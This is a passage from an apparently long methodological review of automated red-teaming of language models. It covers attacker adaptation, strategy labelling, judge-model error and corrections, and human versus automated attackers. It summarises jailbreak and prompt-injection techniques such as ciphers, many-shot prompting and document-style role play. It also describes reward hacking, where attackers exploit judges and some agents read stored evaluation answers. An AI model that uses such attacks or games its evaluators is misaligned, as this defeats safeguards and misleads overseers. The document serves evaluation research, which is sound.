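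Zhou and colleagues tested the library itself on Llama 3.1 70B. The system succeeded on 75% of requests with only the human-written attacks and on 78% with only the attacks the agent had added. With the full library, it succeeded on 82% according to the table but 86% according to the accompanying text. The correct figure is probably 82%, which also appears in two other tables. The discrepancy matters because the margin of error is about 7 points if each version faced the main experiment's 240 requests and the results are independent. A rise from 75% to 82% would then be at the edge of that margin, while a rise to 86% would be outside it.

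Even a real improvement would not show that the system invents strategies in response to its target. The agent added its attacks before the test, and most of them came from published research. It also checked them on part of HarmBench, which gave them an advantage on the final test. The best combination pairs two of the original human-written attacks, and it succeeded on 83% of requests when the researchers applied it to all of them. This figure is biased because they picked the combination after comparing many on the same requests. But it suggests that a fixed attack, once found, can do as well as a system that chooses an attack for each request.

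### When the attacker rewrites its own strategy

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, give the attacker more room to invent. They classify PAIR and *Tree of Attacks* as methods that refine prompts within a fixed strategy, while their own system has a coding agent, Claude Code, edit the program that generates the attacks. The agent runs the program for five minutes and sees the success rate of each technique, examples of the replies and the judges' reasons. It then guesses why the result went up or down, changes the program and runs it again. If the overall score doesn't improve, it undoes the change.

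The researchers tested how much this freedom helps by running three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. All three started with the same nine techniques. The first could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also write new strategies in ordinary language, and the third could rewrite the whole program. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

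| What the agent could change | First cycle | Average, cycles 18–30 | Best cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 17.1 | 46 | 55 |
| Numbers and written strategies | 30.0 | 64 | 83 |
| The whole program | 21.1 | 79 | 85 |

Agents that could add to the list of strategies did much better than the one that could only reweight it. This is the best evidence here that going beyond the examples helps, though each version was run only once. Success rates in the first cycle differed by up to 13 points across runs, even though the strategy and target were the same, so single cycles are noisy. The averages over 13 cycles are more reliable.

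The comparison is also flawed because some of the advantage of the agent with full freedom came from memory rather than from discoveries made during the test. In its second cycle, this agent added five techniques based on what it knew from earlier runs of the system, and its success rate rose from 21.1% to 50.0%. The numbers-only agent was also free to use such knowledge but could do little with it. In addition, all three agents saw the full diagnostics, so the experiment measures the value of freedom to act on feedback, not the value of the feedback itself. A fourth agent that could rewrite the program but saw no results would have helped to separate the two effects.

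The agent went beyond the strategies it was given, but not far beyond what other people already knew. It wrote eight programs that produce messages in the form of official documents, such as incident reports and training manuals. Each combines two or more of the original techniques, mostly role play with a professional pretext. In a separate run against two harder models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the original techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time. After about 100 cycles, the agent turned to two other methods, hiding requests in a cipher and placing many harmless examples before them. These methods produced 97% of the successes in that run, but simpler encoding was already on the starting list, and researchers had published the many-example attack in 2024.

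The agent's notes also show how easily an attacker can adapt to chance results. The numbers-only agent promoted one technique after it succeeded in all three attempts, but the technique then failed in the next 12. In the unrestricted run, another technique succeeded in six out of six attempts and then in only four out of 13. These changes followed feedback, so they meet the first condition for adaptation, but the feedback was mostly noise.

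### Labelling strategies and counting switches

To tell whether an attacker changed its strategy, someone has to label the strategies in its messages. Before looking at the results, the tester should define each category and give a borderline case for it. The tester should also allow multiple labels per message, because attackers often combine strategies. The labellers should not know whether a message comes from the version with feedback, or see the reply that preceded it. Otherwise, they may read a change of strategy into a message because the reply led them to expect one.

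Two people should label the same sample independently so that the tester can check how well they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label the same messages, and each labels 70% of them role play and 30% something else. If they agree on 80% of the messages, kappa is only 0.52, because they would agree on 58% by chance. Labels this unreliable will create false switches, because the same strategy may get different labels on consecutive turns.

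The number of categories matters just as much. Zymet and colleagues started with more than 13,000 tactics, but a clustering program sorted the successful ones from one experiment into nine families. Nearly every attempt counts as a switch in strategy if each tactic is its own strategy, but far fewer do if each family is. The eight programs in AutoRISE can likewise be counted as eight new strategies or as variations on role play, depending on the categories.

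Even with good labels, frequent switching may be random. An attacker that chooses category *i* with probability *p*(*i*) on every turn, whatever has happened before, switches with probability

1 − Σ *p*(*i*)²

Of the successful tactics in the nine families, 31% were fictional framing, 27% role play, 22% obfuscation and 9% false justification. An attacker that picked at random in those proportions would switch families about 77% of the time. A high switching rate is therefore no evidence of adaptation, and the tester has to look at when the attacker switches.

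Suppose two attackers each fail 100 times against the library chatbots. In 40 of each attacker's failures, the chatbot gives an informative reply that explains why the current approach can't work, for example by saying that staff never ask for the code word in the chat. In the other 60, it gives a stock refusal.

| Type of reply | Failures | Switches by attacker A | Switches by attacker B |
|---|---|---|---|
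| Informative | 40 | 36 (90%) | 16 (40%) |
| Stock refusal | 60 | 4 (7%) | 24 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 40 (40%) | 40 (40%) |

Both attackers switch 40 times, but attacker A is 83 percentage points more likely to switch after an informative reply than after an uninformative one, while attacker B is equally likely to switch after either. With this many failures, a difference of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance. The tester must classify the replies without seeing what the attacker did next, or the switches will influence the classification. Assigning the replies at random is better still, because informative replies might otherwise come mostly late in a scenario, when an attacker on a fixed schedule would switch anyway.

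To use a reply well, an attacker must choose the right strategy as well as switch at the right time. If attacker A picks at random from four other strategies, about 9 of its 36 switches will land on the one the reply suggested. If 30 do, it has probably used the reply's content. An informative reply can also be a reason not to switch. When the chatbot accidentally reveals that the code word is a bird, a good attacker keeps using the strategy that worked, but it would then score lower on a simple count of switches.

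### Measuring diversity and novelty

Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers often measure variety automatically. A program turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares messages by cosine similarity:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when the texts have less in common. Diversity is usually one minus the average similarity over all pairs of messages. Novelty measures how much new messages differ from old ones. In AutoRISE, a message is novel if its similarity to every message from the last three cycles is below 0.85, and the novelty score is the share of messages that are novel.

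A paraphrased attack can pass this test without using a new strategy. For example, the same role play may fall below the threshold if it has a new character, setting and writing style. Conversely, different strategies, such as an appeal to authority and a guessing game, can score as similar because both are about the same code word. An attacker could also rotate through old strategies, and each would count as novel if it had been out of use for more than three cycles.

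In the AutoRISE experiments, agents earned points for novelty. When the agent that could write new strategies added one, its novelty score recovered for a cycle or two and then fell again. Its diversity score levelled off at about 0.40 regardless of how many strategies it had. To restore novelty, the agent with full freedom added a new surface form by inventing another type of document. A new document type raises the novelty score but may not expose any new weakness in the target.

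Simple counts of distinct requests can mislead too. Against Mistral 7B, the exploiting selector of Zymet and colleagues succeeded with 2,613 distinct requests, compared with 2,408 for random choice. It looks more diverse by that count only because it had more than twice as many successes. Distinct requests made up 46% of its successes, compared with 96% for random choice, and the selector's requests were also more similar to one another on average.

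An attacker whose attacks show little diversity may still be adapting. If role play works 60% of the time against a target and everything else works 10%, an attacker that learns from feedback should settle on role play. An attacker that can only use role play will produce the same transcripts. To distinguish them, the tester can change the target partway through so that role play stops working, then count how many attempts each attacker needs to find another strategy.

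In *AUTO-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to attackers that search for strategies during training. They defend the target against the strategies from a first round, then attack it again. Against Vicuna 7B, the success rate of their own method fell from 56.4% to 46.8%. An attacker that wrote new strategies after seeing four examples fell from 29.6% to 6.3%, and one that had trained on successful strategies fell from 36.9% to 5.2%. Most of the later attacks from those two were apparently similar enough to their earlier ones for the defence to stop them. Paraphrases are less likely to pass as new strategies under this measure than under text similarity, but that depends on the defence. One that blocks only particular wording would let paraphrases through, and they would then count as new.

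## Can a judge model's scores be trusted?

Testers can use a judge model's scores to compare attackers if they know how often the judge is wrong about each attacker's results, but they often don't know this. A judge that rarely makes mistakes on single replies can still produce a badly wrong success rate when an attacker makes many attempts or learns which replies score well.

### How a judge model works

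A judge model is usually an ordinary language model whose instructions contain a rubric, a written list of criteria. It reads the attack goal and the target's reply, then returns a number, a verdict or both. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), for example, GPT-4.1 gives each reply three marks from 0 to 10. The first, *a*, is for how well the reply matches the intent of the request, *c* is for how harmful its content is, and *d* is for how detailed it is. The score is

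*a* × (*c* + *d*) ÷ 200

A reply with marks of 9 for relevance, 8 for harm and 6 for detail scores 0.63. An equally harmful and detailed reply about something else, with a relevance mark of 1, scores only 0.07. Because the relevance mark multiplies the others, an attacker can't earn a high score by getting harmful text on the wrong subject.

The tester chooses a threshold to turn scores into successes and failures. In the library scenario, the judge gave 5 points when the chatbot revealed that the code word was the name of a bird, and 10 when it revealed the word itself. With a threshold of 5, the hint would count as a success. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real successes.

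Horal, Pina and colleagues (*RedTWIZ*, 2025) faced the same trade-off when they chose a judge for a contest in which attackers tried to make coding assistants write malicious code. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 98.8% of the malicious code, but only 62.5% of the replies it flagged were malicious. A smaller Llama model they had trained for the task flagged 75.0%, and 88.2% of its flags were correct. They chose the smaller model because a planner also used the judge's verdicts to decide which attacks to try next, and false alarms would have led it to target weaknesses that the assistant didn't have.

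### Guiding the attacker and measuring the result

A judge can guide the attacker by scoring its attempts during a scenario, and it can measure the result by deciding whether the attacker succeeded. Researchers often use one judge for both jobs, as in *ATTCK-R* (2026).

The attacker keeps changing its message until the judge accepts a reply. If the judge is wrong about that reply, running the same judge again will probably give the same wrong answer. Such errors can also inflate the measured gain from adaptation, because only an attacker with feedback can learn what its judge tends to accept. This may have happened in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

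In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report a 100% success rate against all 36 models they attacked. Their judge, Qwen3-8B, scores each attempt, stops the search when it accepts a reply, and supplies the final result. They acknowledge that 100% means only that every search ended in an acceptance within its limit. A search usually starts with 24 messages, and in the median search the judge accepted a reply to one of them before any revision. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, 24 harmless replies will produce at least one false success 38% of the time. The longest search used 5,589 queries, enough to make a false success almost certain at that error rate.

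To check their judge, Qwen3-8B, Alotaibi and Ahmed had GPT-4 and a Mistral model rate 365 of the targets' replies. All three judges agreed on 80% of them. According to the paper's text, Qwen3-8B was stricter in 54 of its 60 disagreements with GPT-4, so GPT-4 would have reported even more successes. But according to the legend of the accompanying table, Qwen3-8B was the more lenient judge, counting 237 replies as successes to GPT-4's 189. Either the text or the legend is wrong, and the argument that Qwen3-8B was not too lenient depends on the text being right. The sample also mixes accepted and rejected replies, so the overall agreement doesn't show how many of the replies that ended a search were really harmful.

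### How judge errors change the success rate

Let α be the true success rate, the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds by the tester's definition. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those successes that the judge counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that the judge counts as successes.

The judge's count has two parts. Real successes make up a share α of the scenarios, and the judge recognises a fraction TPR of them. Failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge mistakes a fraction FPR of them for successes. On average, the measured success rate is therefore

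expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally vulnerable systems can look different. In their example, the true attack success rate is 50% for both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

Those figures imply that, against the first system, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks as successes, but also 30% of failed ones. In 100 scenarios, it would count 60 successes, 45 of them real and 15 false. Against the second system, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones, which gives 46 successes, 38 of them real and 8 false. The second system looks 14 points safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

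Changing the judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published comparison in which a rule-based judge scored an attack's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet. Since both judges scored the same attack, at least one must have been seriously wrong about at least one model.

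The formula also shows what judge errors do to the gain from adaptation. If the error rates are the same with and without feedback, subtracting one success rate from the other gives

measured gain = (TPR − FPR) × true gain

If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, a true gain of 14 points is measured as 8.4 points. As long as the judge's error rates are constant and it does better than chance, its errors make a real gain look smaller but don't create one where none exists.

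If a judge's error rates differ between attacks made with and without feedback, feedback can appear to help when it has no effect. Suppose an attacker succeeds 38% of the time both with and without feedback, and the judge recognises 90% of those successes. If the judge also mistakes 5% of failures for successes without feedback and 20% with it, the measured success rates are 37.3% and 46.6%, a false gain of about nine points.

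### How false successes accumulate

The error rates in the formula apply to whole scenarios, but testers usually check a judge on single replies. Suppose a target never gives way, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of its replies. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

The calculation for the repetition baseline also applies to the judge's mistakes. At this error rate, a perfectly secure target would appear to fail in 18% of scenarios if each gets ten attempts, and in 87% if each gets a hundred.

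Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that misreads one kind of refusal will probably misread it again, so its mistakes may be concentrated in a few scenarios. In the extreme case, if it misread every reply in 2% of scenarios and none in the rest, the false success rate would stay at 2% however many attempts the attacker made. The judge's accuracy on single replies doesn't determine where between 2% and 64% the false success rate falls, so the tester has to measure that rate separately.

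Accumulated false successes can also hide adaptation by inflating the scores of both versions of the attacker. If the judge counts 64% of scenarios without a real success as successes, a true gain of 14 points appears as only about five, even if the judge never misses a real success.

A judge with high overall accuracy can also be wrong about most of the replies it flags as successes. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and the judge flags 90% of the successes and 2% of the failures. It classifies about 98% of all replies correctly. But its precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes, is only 31%, because failures are far more common. Precision therefore matters most for well-defended targets, where few attempts succeed.

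### How often judges agree with people

Published estimates of how well judges agree with people range from little better than chance to better than people agree with each other.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic findings. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected human ratings of 6,642 replies. On a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, four published safety judges were, on average, only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing.

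The judges may still do better than a coin toss on other replies. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The test therefore shows how judges perform on difficult replies from fairly small models. Those are still the replies that matter most when an attacker needs only one success. The counts in the paper suggest that people considered just 22% of the flagged replies harmful, although the text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.

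The results were worst for attacks that make many attempts. The Best-of-N jailbreak could make up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack.

Other studies found much better agreement. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) compared a GPT-5-mini judge with two people on 288 replies, half of them labelled harmful. The judge agreed with one person on 82.3% of replies and with the other on 81.2%, while the two people agreed with each other on only 76.0%. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from people's different views of what counts as harm, and no judge can match both people when they disagree. These replies came from an attack that retrains the target, so nobody had searched for messages that would mislead the judge.

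The choice of judge also makes a large difference. *ATTCK-R* compared three judges against labels that two doctoral students in cybersecurity gave to 279 conversations. GPT-OSS-20B, which the paper then used as the judge for its results, had an F1 score of 86%, compared with 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen-3-8B. F1 combines precision with the share of real violations found. The 86% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same conversations to choose the best judge and to score it.

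A judge may also do worse outside the sample its developers used to adjust it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions were refined until it exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. With the same instructions, it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 projects. This judge assessed software agents rather than attacks, but a red-teaming judge could fail in the same way.

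Errors in a judge's scores don't always change a comparison. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), five people reviewed the targets' replies to attacks, and a reply counted as a successful jailbreak if at least three of them said it was. The success rates from these reviews, such as 88% for o1-mini and 84% for o3-mini, were slightly lower than those from judge models, but the targets came out in the same order. A judge may therefore be accurate enough to rank targets that differ widely but not to measure a gain of a few points.

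### Reward hacking

An attacker that receives scores can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) relates reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Suppose the judge in the library scenario is a program that searches each reply for the word "heron". The attacker asks the chatbot for a list of wading birds. The list includes herons, so the judge records a success, although the chatbot hasn't revealed which bird is the code word. If the attacker repeats requests that score well, it will keep asking for lists of birds. Its behaviour depends on feedback and its measured success rate rises, so it appears to meet both conditions for adaptation, even though it has adapted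 only to the judge and learned nothing about the target's weaknesses.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an attacker that raised its score with repetitive text, which exploited a known bias of language models but revealed nothing useful about the defence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that was improving an agent's instructions. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the program made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed introduction full of those words. The scores rose, although the explanations were no better.

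In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied the problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia by training an attacker against the bank's own safeguards. In one task, the attacker had to disguise a given piece of personal information so that a detector would miss it. The easiest way to get past the detector is to leave the information out, so the researchers gave no credit unless the exact information was present.

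Liu and colleagues also found mistakes by their main judge, Claude Opus 4.8. They picked out 274 attacks that the judge had scored as successes, even though its own explanations suggested that the target had done something undesirable but unrelated to the goal. One of the researchers reviewed all 274 and found that the attacker had not achieved its goal in any of them. Because they had looked for suspicious cases, this doesn't show how common such mistakes are. They also point out that a judge's mistake doesn't prove that the attacker had learned to exploit it.

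The risk of reward hacking seems to depend on how predictable the judge is. Padmakumar and colleagues found little reward hacking when a judge model scored their attacker with many different rubrics. In their earlier experiments, an attacker trained on one goal with a single automatic detector as the judge wrote simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often.

### Seven attackers and seven judges

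An experiment from Microsoft Research shows how hard it is to separate a judge's two jobs. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses each test result to choose the next test. The system picks one of 12 kinds of risk, such as prompt injection or hallucination, and a strategy for testing it. The attacker reads a summary of earlier tests, including the judge's reasons, and writes a new test. The target replies, and the judge decides whether the target failed and how seriously. The system saves the result and starts the next round.

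To choose a risk adaptively, the system draws a random number for each one from a beta distribution:

θ ~ Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of tests so far for that risk, and *f* is the number of failures the judge found. The system tests the risk with the highest draw, which keeps it exploring in the same way as the selector built by Zymet and colleagues. After six failures in ten tests, a risk's draws average 58%, while an untested risk's draws average 50% but vary more. If the judge reports false failures for one risk, the system will run more of its tests on that risk.

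Zhang and colleagues compared this loop with static replay, which sends stored test prompts to the target unchanged and doesn't use the results. The loop found a higher rate of failures for every target tested with both methods. Replay found almost no failures in tests of agents.

This comparison does not show that adaptation caused the improvement, because the attacker also rewrote the prompts. A rewritten prompt may work better than the old one even if the attacker has never seen the target's replies. Isolating the effect of adaptation would require the same attacker to rewrite the same prompts without any record of earlier results, and a program to choose the risks at random.

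In one set of experiments, the stored prompts came from collections of harmful requests and malicious tasks, but the loop also tested for hallucination and for refusing harmless requests. Those failures were common, while the failure rate for jailbreaks was among the lowest. Some of the extra failures were therefore of a kind that the stored prompts weren't designed to test for.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried seven models as attackers and the same seven as judges, with Kimi K2.6 always as the target. The table summarises the failure rate per test, in percent, for the 49 combinations.

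| Attacker | Lowest (judge) | Highest (judge) | Average over seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.7 (Gemini) | 27.0 (Kimi) | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.7 (DeepSeek) | 34.0 (GPT) | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1 (Claude) | 22.0 (Gemini) | 12.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.3 (Grok and Kimi) | 21.7 (GLM) | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7 (Claude) | 77.0 (Gemini) | 57.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.3 (Grok) | 38.7 (GPT) | 25.8 |
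| Kimi K2.6 | 15.0 (Grok) | 28.8 (DeepSeek) | 21.1 |

The same target's measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, depending on which models attacked and judged. Even when GPT-5.5 was always the attacker, the rate ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on the judge.

The scores don't establish that Gemini is a lenient judge and Claude a strict one, because each of the seven judges guided its own run and so scored different tests. Gemini gave the highest rate of any judge when GPT-5.5 attacked but the lowest when Claude attacked. Gemini's feedback may have steered GPT-5.5 towards real weaknesses, or Gemini may have made more mistakes on the replies that GPT-5.5 obtained. Each combination was run only once, so chance may also have contributed.

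Let *F*(*a*, *g*, *m*) be the failure rate when attacker *a* receives feedback from judge *g* and judge *m* scores the result. In the experiment, *g* and *m* were always the same model. If all seven judges rescored the saved transcripts from all 49 runs, the tester would have 343 rates without attacking the target again. Comparing rates across *m* with *g* fixed would show how the judges differ in scoring, and comparing them across *g* with *m* fixed would show how the judges' feedback differs in its effect on the attacker.

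Two smaller checks suggest that steering matters more. When all seven judges scored the static replay, their failure rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. But 5.5% of 76 prompts is only about four failures, so this mostly shows that the judges agree on easy cases.

In the other check, six models reviewed 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi was attacker, target and judge, and they agreed with 98.9% of them. But the failure rate with Kimi in all three roles was 17.5%, so even a reviewer that never reported a failure would have agreed with roughly 82% of the verdicts. The reviewers were also all language models, which may share blind spots, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the original verdicts may have influenced the reviewers. Still, if judges agree this closely on the same replies, differences in scoring alone are unlikely to explain a range of 49 points.

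### Reducing judge error

The simplest improvement is to measure success with a judge that the attacker has never received scores from. Padmakumar and colleagues did this when they trained their attacker with rubrics and tested it with separate detectors. The attacker still did better after training, so it had learned more than how to satisfy the rubrics. A held-out judge offers less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the one that gave the attacker feedback.

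Adding judges also helps less when they make the same mistakes. If two judges each mistake 2% of failed attacks for successes and their errors are independent, both will make that mistake on the same attack only 0.04% of the time. Requiring both to agree would then cut the chance of at least one false success in 50 failed attempts from 64% to 2%. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges tend to be wrong about the same replies. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on replies that the other three had all misjudged. The three judges in *ADVERSA*, described earlier, could therefore have agreed and still been wrong. Requiring agreement also means missing more real successes.

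Where possible, the tester should check what happened instead of relying on a judge model's score. In a simulated office, a program can check whether the agent forwarded the email. Liu and colleagues count a system's hidden instructions as leaked if the reply contains any eight consecutive words from them. They also count an empty reply, or a score that the program can't read, as a failed attack, so that a crash isn't recorded as a success, and they exclude these episodes from training.

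Such checks work only when the goal has a result that a program can recognise, and an attacker with tools may still find a way around them. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents read the answers in folders that held the results of previous evaluations. The attacker should therefore have no access to the judge's files.

For other goals, people should review a random sample of the judge's verdicts without knowing which version of the attacker produced each one. The sample should include replies the judge rejected, since checking those is the only way to find out how many successes it missed. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method. In a test of adaptation, the tester should also report it separately for the attacker with and without feedback.

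Ending a scenario as soon as the judge accepts a reply makes human review harder, because if a reviewer rejects that reply, nobody knows whether a later attempt would have succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Running every scenario to the end of its query budget also solves this problem.

Once the tester has estimated the error rates, the earlier formula can be turned around:

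α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The correction gives 50% for both systems, whose measured rates were 60% and 46%. The correction works badly for a poor judge. If the TPR is 55% and the FPR is 45%, an error of one point in the measured rate changes the estimate of α by ten points.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, describes another correction, called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores all *N* scenarios, and people score a random sample of *n* of them:

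corrected rate = judge's rate on all *N* + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge labels 60% of 2,000 scenarios as successes. People review 200 of them and label 50% as successes, while the judge labeled 61% of the same 200 as successes. Subtracting this 11-point difference from 60% gives a corrected rate of 49%. On average, this correction removes the judge's bias, even if the tester doesn't know its cause.

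A judge's scores reduce the margin of error more when the judge is more accurate. In this example, the 95% margin of error is about 6.4 points with the judge that is 80% accurate on the first system. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 6.9 points, so the other 1,800 scores add very little. A judge that is 95% accurate on both successes and failures would reduce the margin to 3.8 points.

The chapter also suggests sending people the cases on which the judge is least certain. This makes better use of their time, but the tester has to give those cases less weight, or the sample will exaggerate the judge's errors.

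A test of adaptation needs this correction twice, once for the version with feedback and once for the version without it. If people review 200 scenarios for each version, the judge is 80% accurate, and the tester treats the two samples as independent, the margin of error on the gain is about nine points. With that margin, the tester can detect a gain of 14 points but not one of five.

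## Do automated attackers find more than human red-teamers?

On one set of scenarios, an automated attacker far outperformed the result its developer reports for human red-teamers. But in a study nine months earlier, a crowd of people collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated attacker failed in almost a third. Automated attackers improved between the two studies, but the studies also counted human success differently, and neither measured whether people or models adapt better.

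### How skilled people adapt

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the winter of 2022–23, soon after the release of ChatGPT. They started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. Some worked on professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time. The researchers asked participants to demonstrate an attack and explain their thinking as they went.

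Few of the red-teamers planned far ahead. One described starting with a question about what the model would do, then losing an hour or two to trial and error. Another rejected the idea of a toolbox, because you know what a tool does, and preferred to talk about powders and potions with unknown effects. Inie and colleagues compare the process to the philosopher Donald Schön's "reflection in action", in which a practitioner explores, tries moves and tests hypotheses all at once.

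Some participants studied the target's replies closely. One looked for every problem in a reply and worked backwards to a fix for each. Another told the model what they had wanted and asked how they should have phrased the request. A third wrote a secret and a rule protecting it into a model's hidden instructions, then attacked that model. Because they knew the secret, they could tell a real leak from an invented one and see how much weight the model gave to different instructions.

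People also changed approach when a conversation went badly. One said that once a model had put werewolves in a story, the only fix was to undo turns until the werewolves were gone. Others started a new session. Both methods avoid a weakness described earlier, in which small models repeat a failed action because it is still in their context.

Not all of this is adaptation. Some people send the same message many times and hope for a lucky reply, which is the repetition baseline done by hand. One participant made a grid of 10 or 20 kinds of attack against attributes such as age and ethnicity, and looked for the combinations where the model failed. Someone could write the whole grid before seeing any replies.

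Participants relied heavily on ideas borrowed from Twitter, Reddit and private chat groups, and one compared the exchange to improvised theatre, with everyone reworking the same idea. One professional team started with an academic framework, but for its next targets it built new tools from what Twitter users had been trying. This borrowing makes human skill hard to compare with a model's, because a borrowed attack benefits from queries that somebody else made. However, most participants kept no organised record of their attempts, whereas an automated attacker can keep a perfect one.

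These interviews show what people say they do but include no success rates. People's explanations of why they changed an attack may be as unreliable as those that some automated attackers write before each new prompt. The demonstrations help a little, because the researchers could watch the attack as well as hear about it.

### A crowd against a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. One part compares human attackers with an automated search on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for agents that handle things like email and travel bookings. The attacker writes text that the agent will read while working, and tries to make the agent do something the user did not ask for.

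More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They typed attacks into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. A program checked whether each attack had worked, and people reviewed disputed results. Participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus one for each token (a short piece of text) in it, and the shortest on each challenge won $200, so people kept refining attacks that already worked.

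The automated search also builds on its results by keeping a pool of past attacks. At each step, it gives some strong attacks and some random ones from the pool to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. Gemini writes eight new attacks, and the program tries them on the target. A critic model scores the target's output from 1 to 10 and writes feedback, and the program later gives both to Gemini. To keep the attacks varied, the program divides the pool into separate groups and keeps the best attack for each combination of length and diversity.

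The researchers avoided a simple pass-or-fail verdict because it would have made the search nearly random. When a detector protected the target, the search also received the detector's confidence score.

People and the search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

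The 100% is the success rate of a whole group, which rises with the number of people just as it would with repeated attempts. If each of 60 people has only a 5% chance of succeeding in a scenario, at least one of them will succeed 95% of the time. The search ran once per scenario, without restarts, and its results varied a lot between runs, so the researchers expect several independent runs would have done much better. It is fairer to compare the search with the best individual, who succeeded in about two more of the 29 scenarios. That difference is too small to rank them, especially as this person was the best of three.

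The paper also reports that people were more efficient, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. But the paper counts a scenario as solved if anyone solves it within a given number of queries. If 300 people each make 50 queries, this measure counts 50, although the target has received 15,000.

Some rules put the human red-teamers at a disadvantage. The competition required them to get the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the search only had to achieve the attacker's goal. The paper's main results drop the extra requirement for humans too, but the humans had still been aiming at the harder goal when they wrote their attacks. They were also trying to be brief, which was not a goal of the search.

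Success rates per attempt are even less informative about human skill. One challenge came in two versions, with and without a detector called PromptGuard. Against five of the six models, people succeeded more often per attempt with the detector than without it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A detector that blocks attacks can't make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each version and what they had already learned from the other.

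The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The researchers suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel searches than in one longer search. This suggests that the attacker soon learned all it could from feedback. It tried many known attacks, including encodings, other languages and fake system messages, but from a quick look the researchers saw no strategy that was new to the literature or the internet.

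### People who write scripts

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a public website where people attack language models in 30 challenges. The site is run by Dreadnode, which built the red-teaming agent described earlier. Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand, which seems to favour automation.

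In this study, "automated" means that a person ran a script. Crucible lets users send messages from a program as well as through a chat page, and supplies sample code. In more than half of the cases counted as automated, the person worked partly by hand and partly with a script. These hybrid cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, and the purely scripted ones 76.9%. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who did not, and does not measure how well a language model attacks on its own.

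The researchers didn't know which users had run scripts, so they inferred it. They first labelled sessions as automated if they had more than 1,000 messages in total or more than 40 in a minute, and as manual if they had ten or fewer in total. They trained a classifier on these labels, then used two language models to review the sessions it flagged. A session counted as automated if either model classified it that way.

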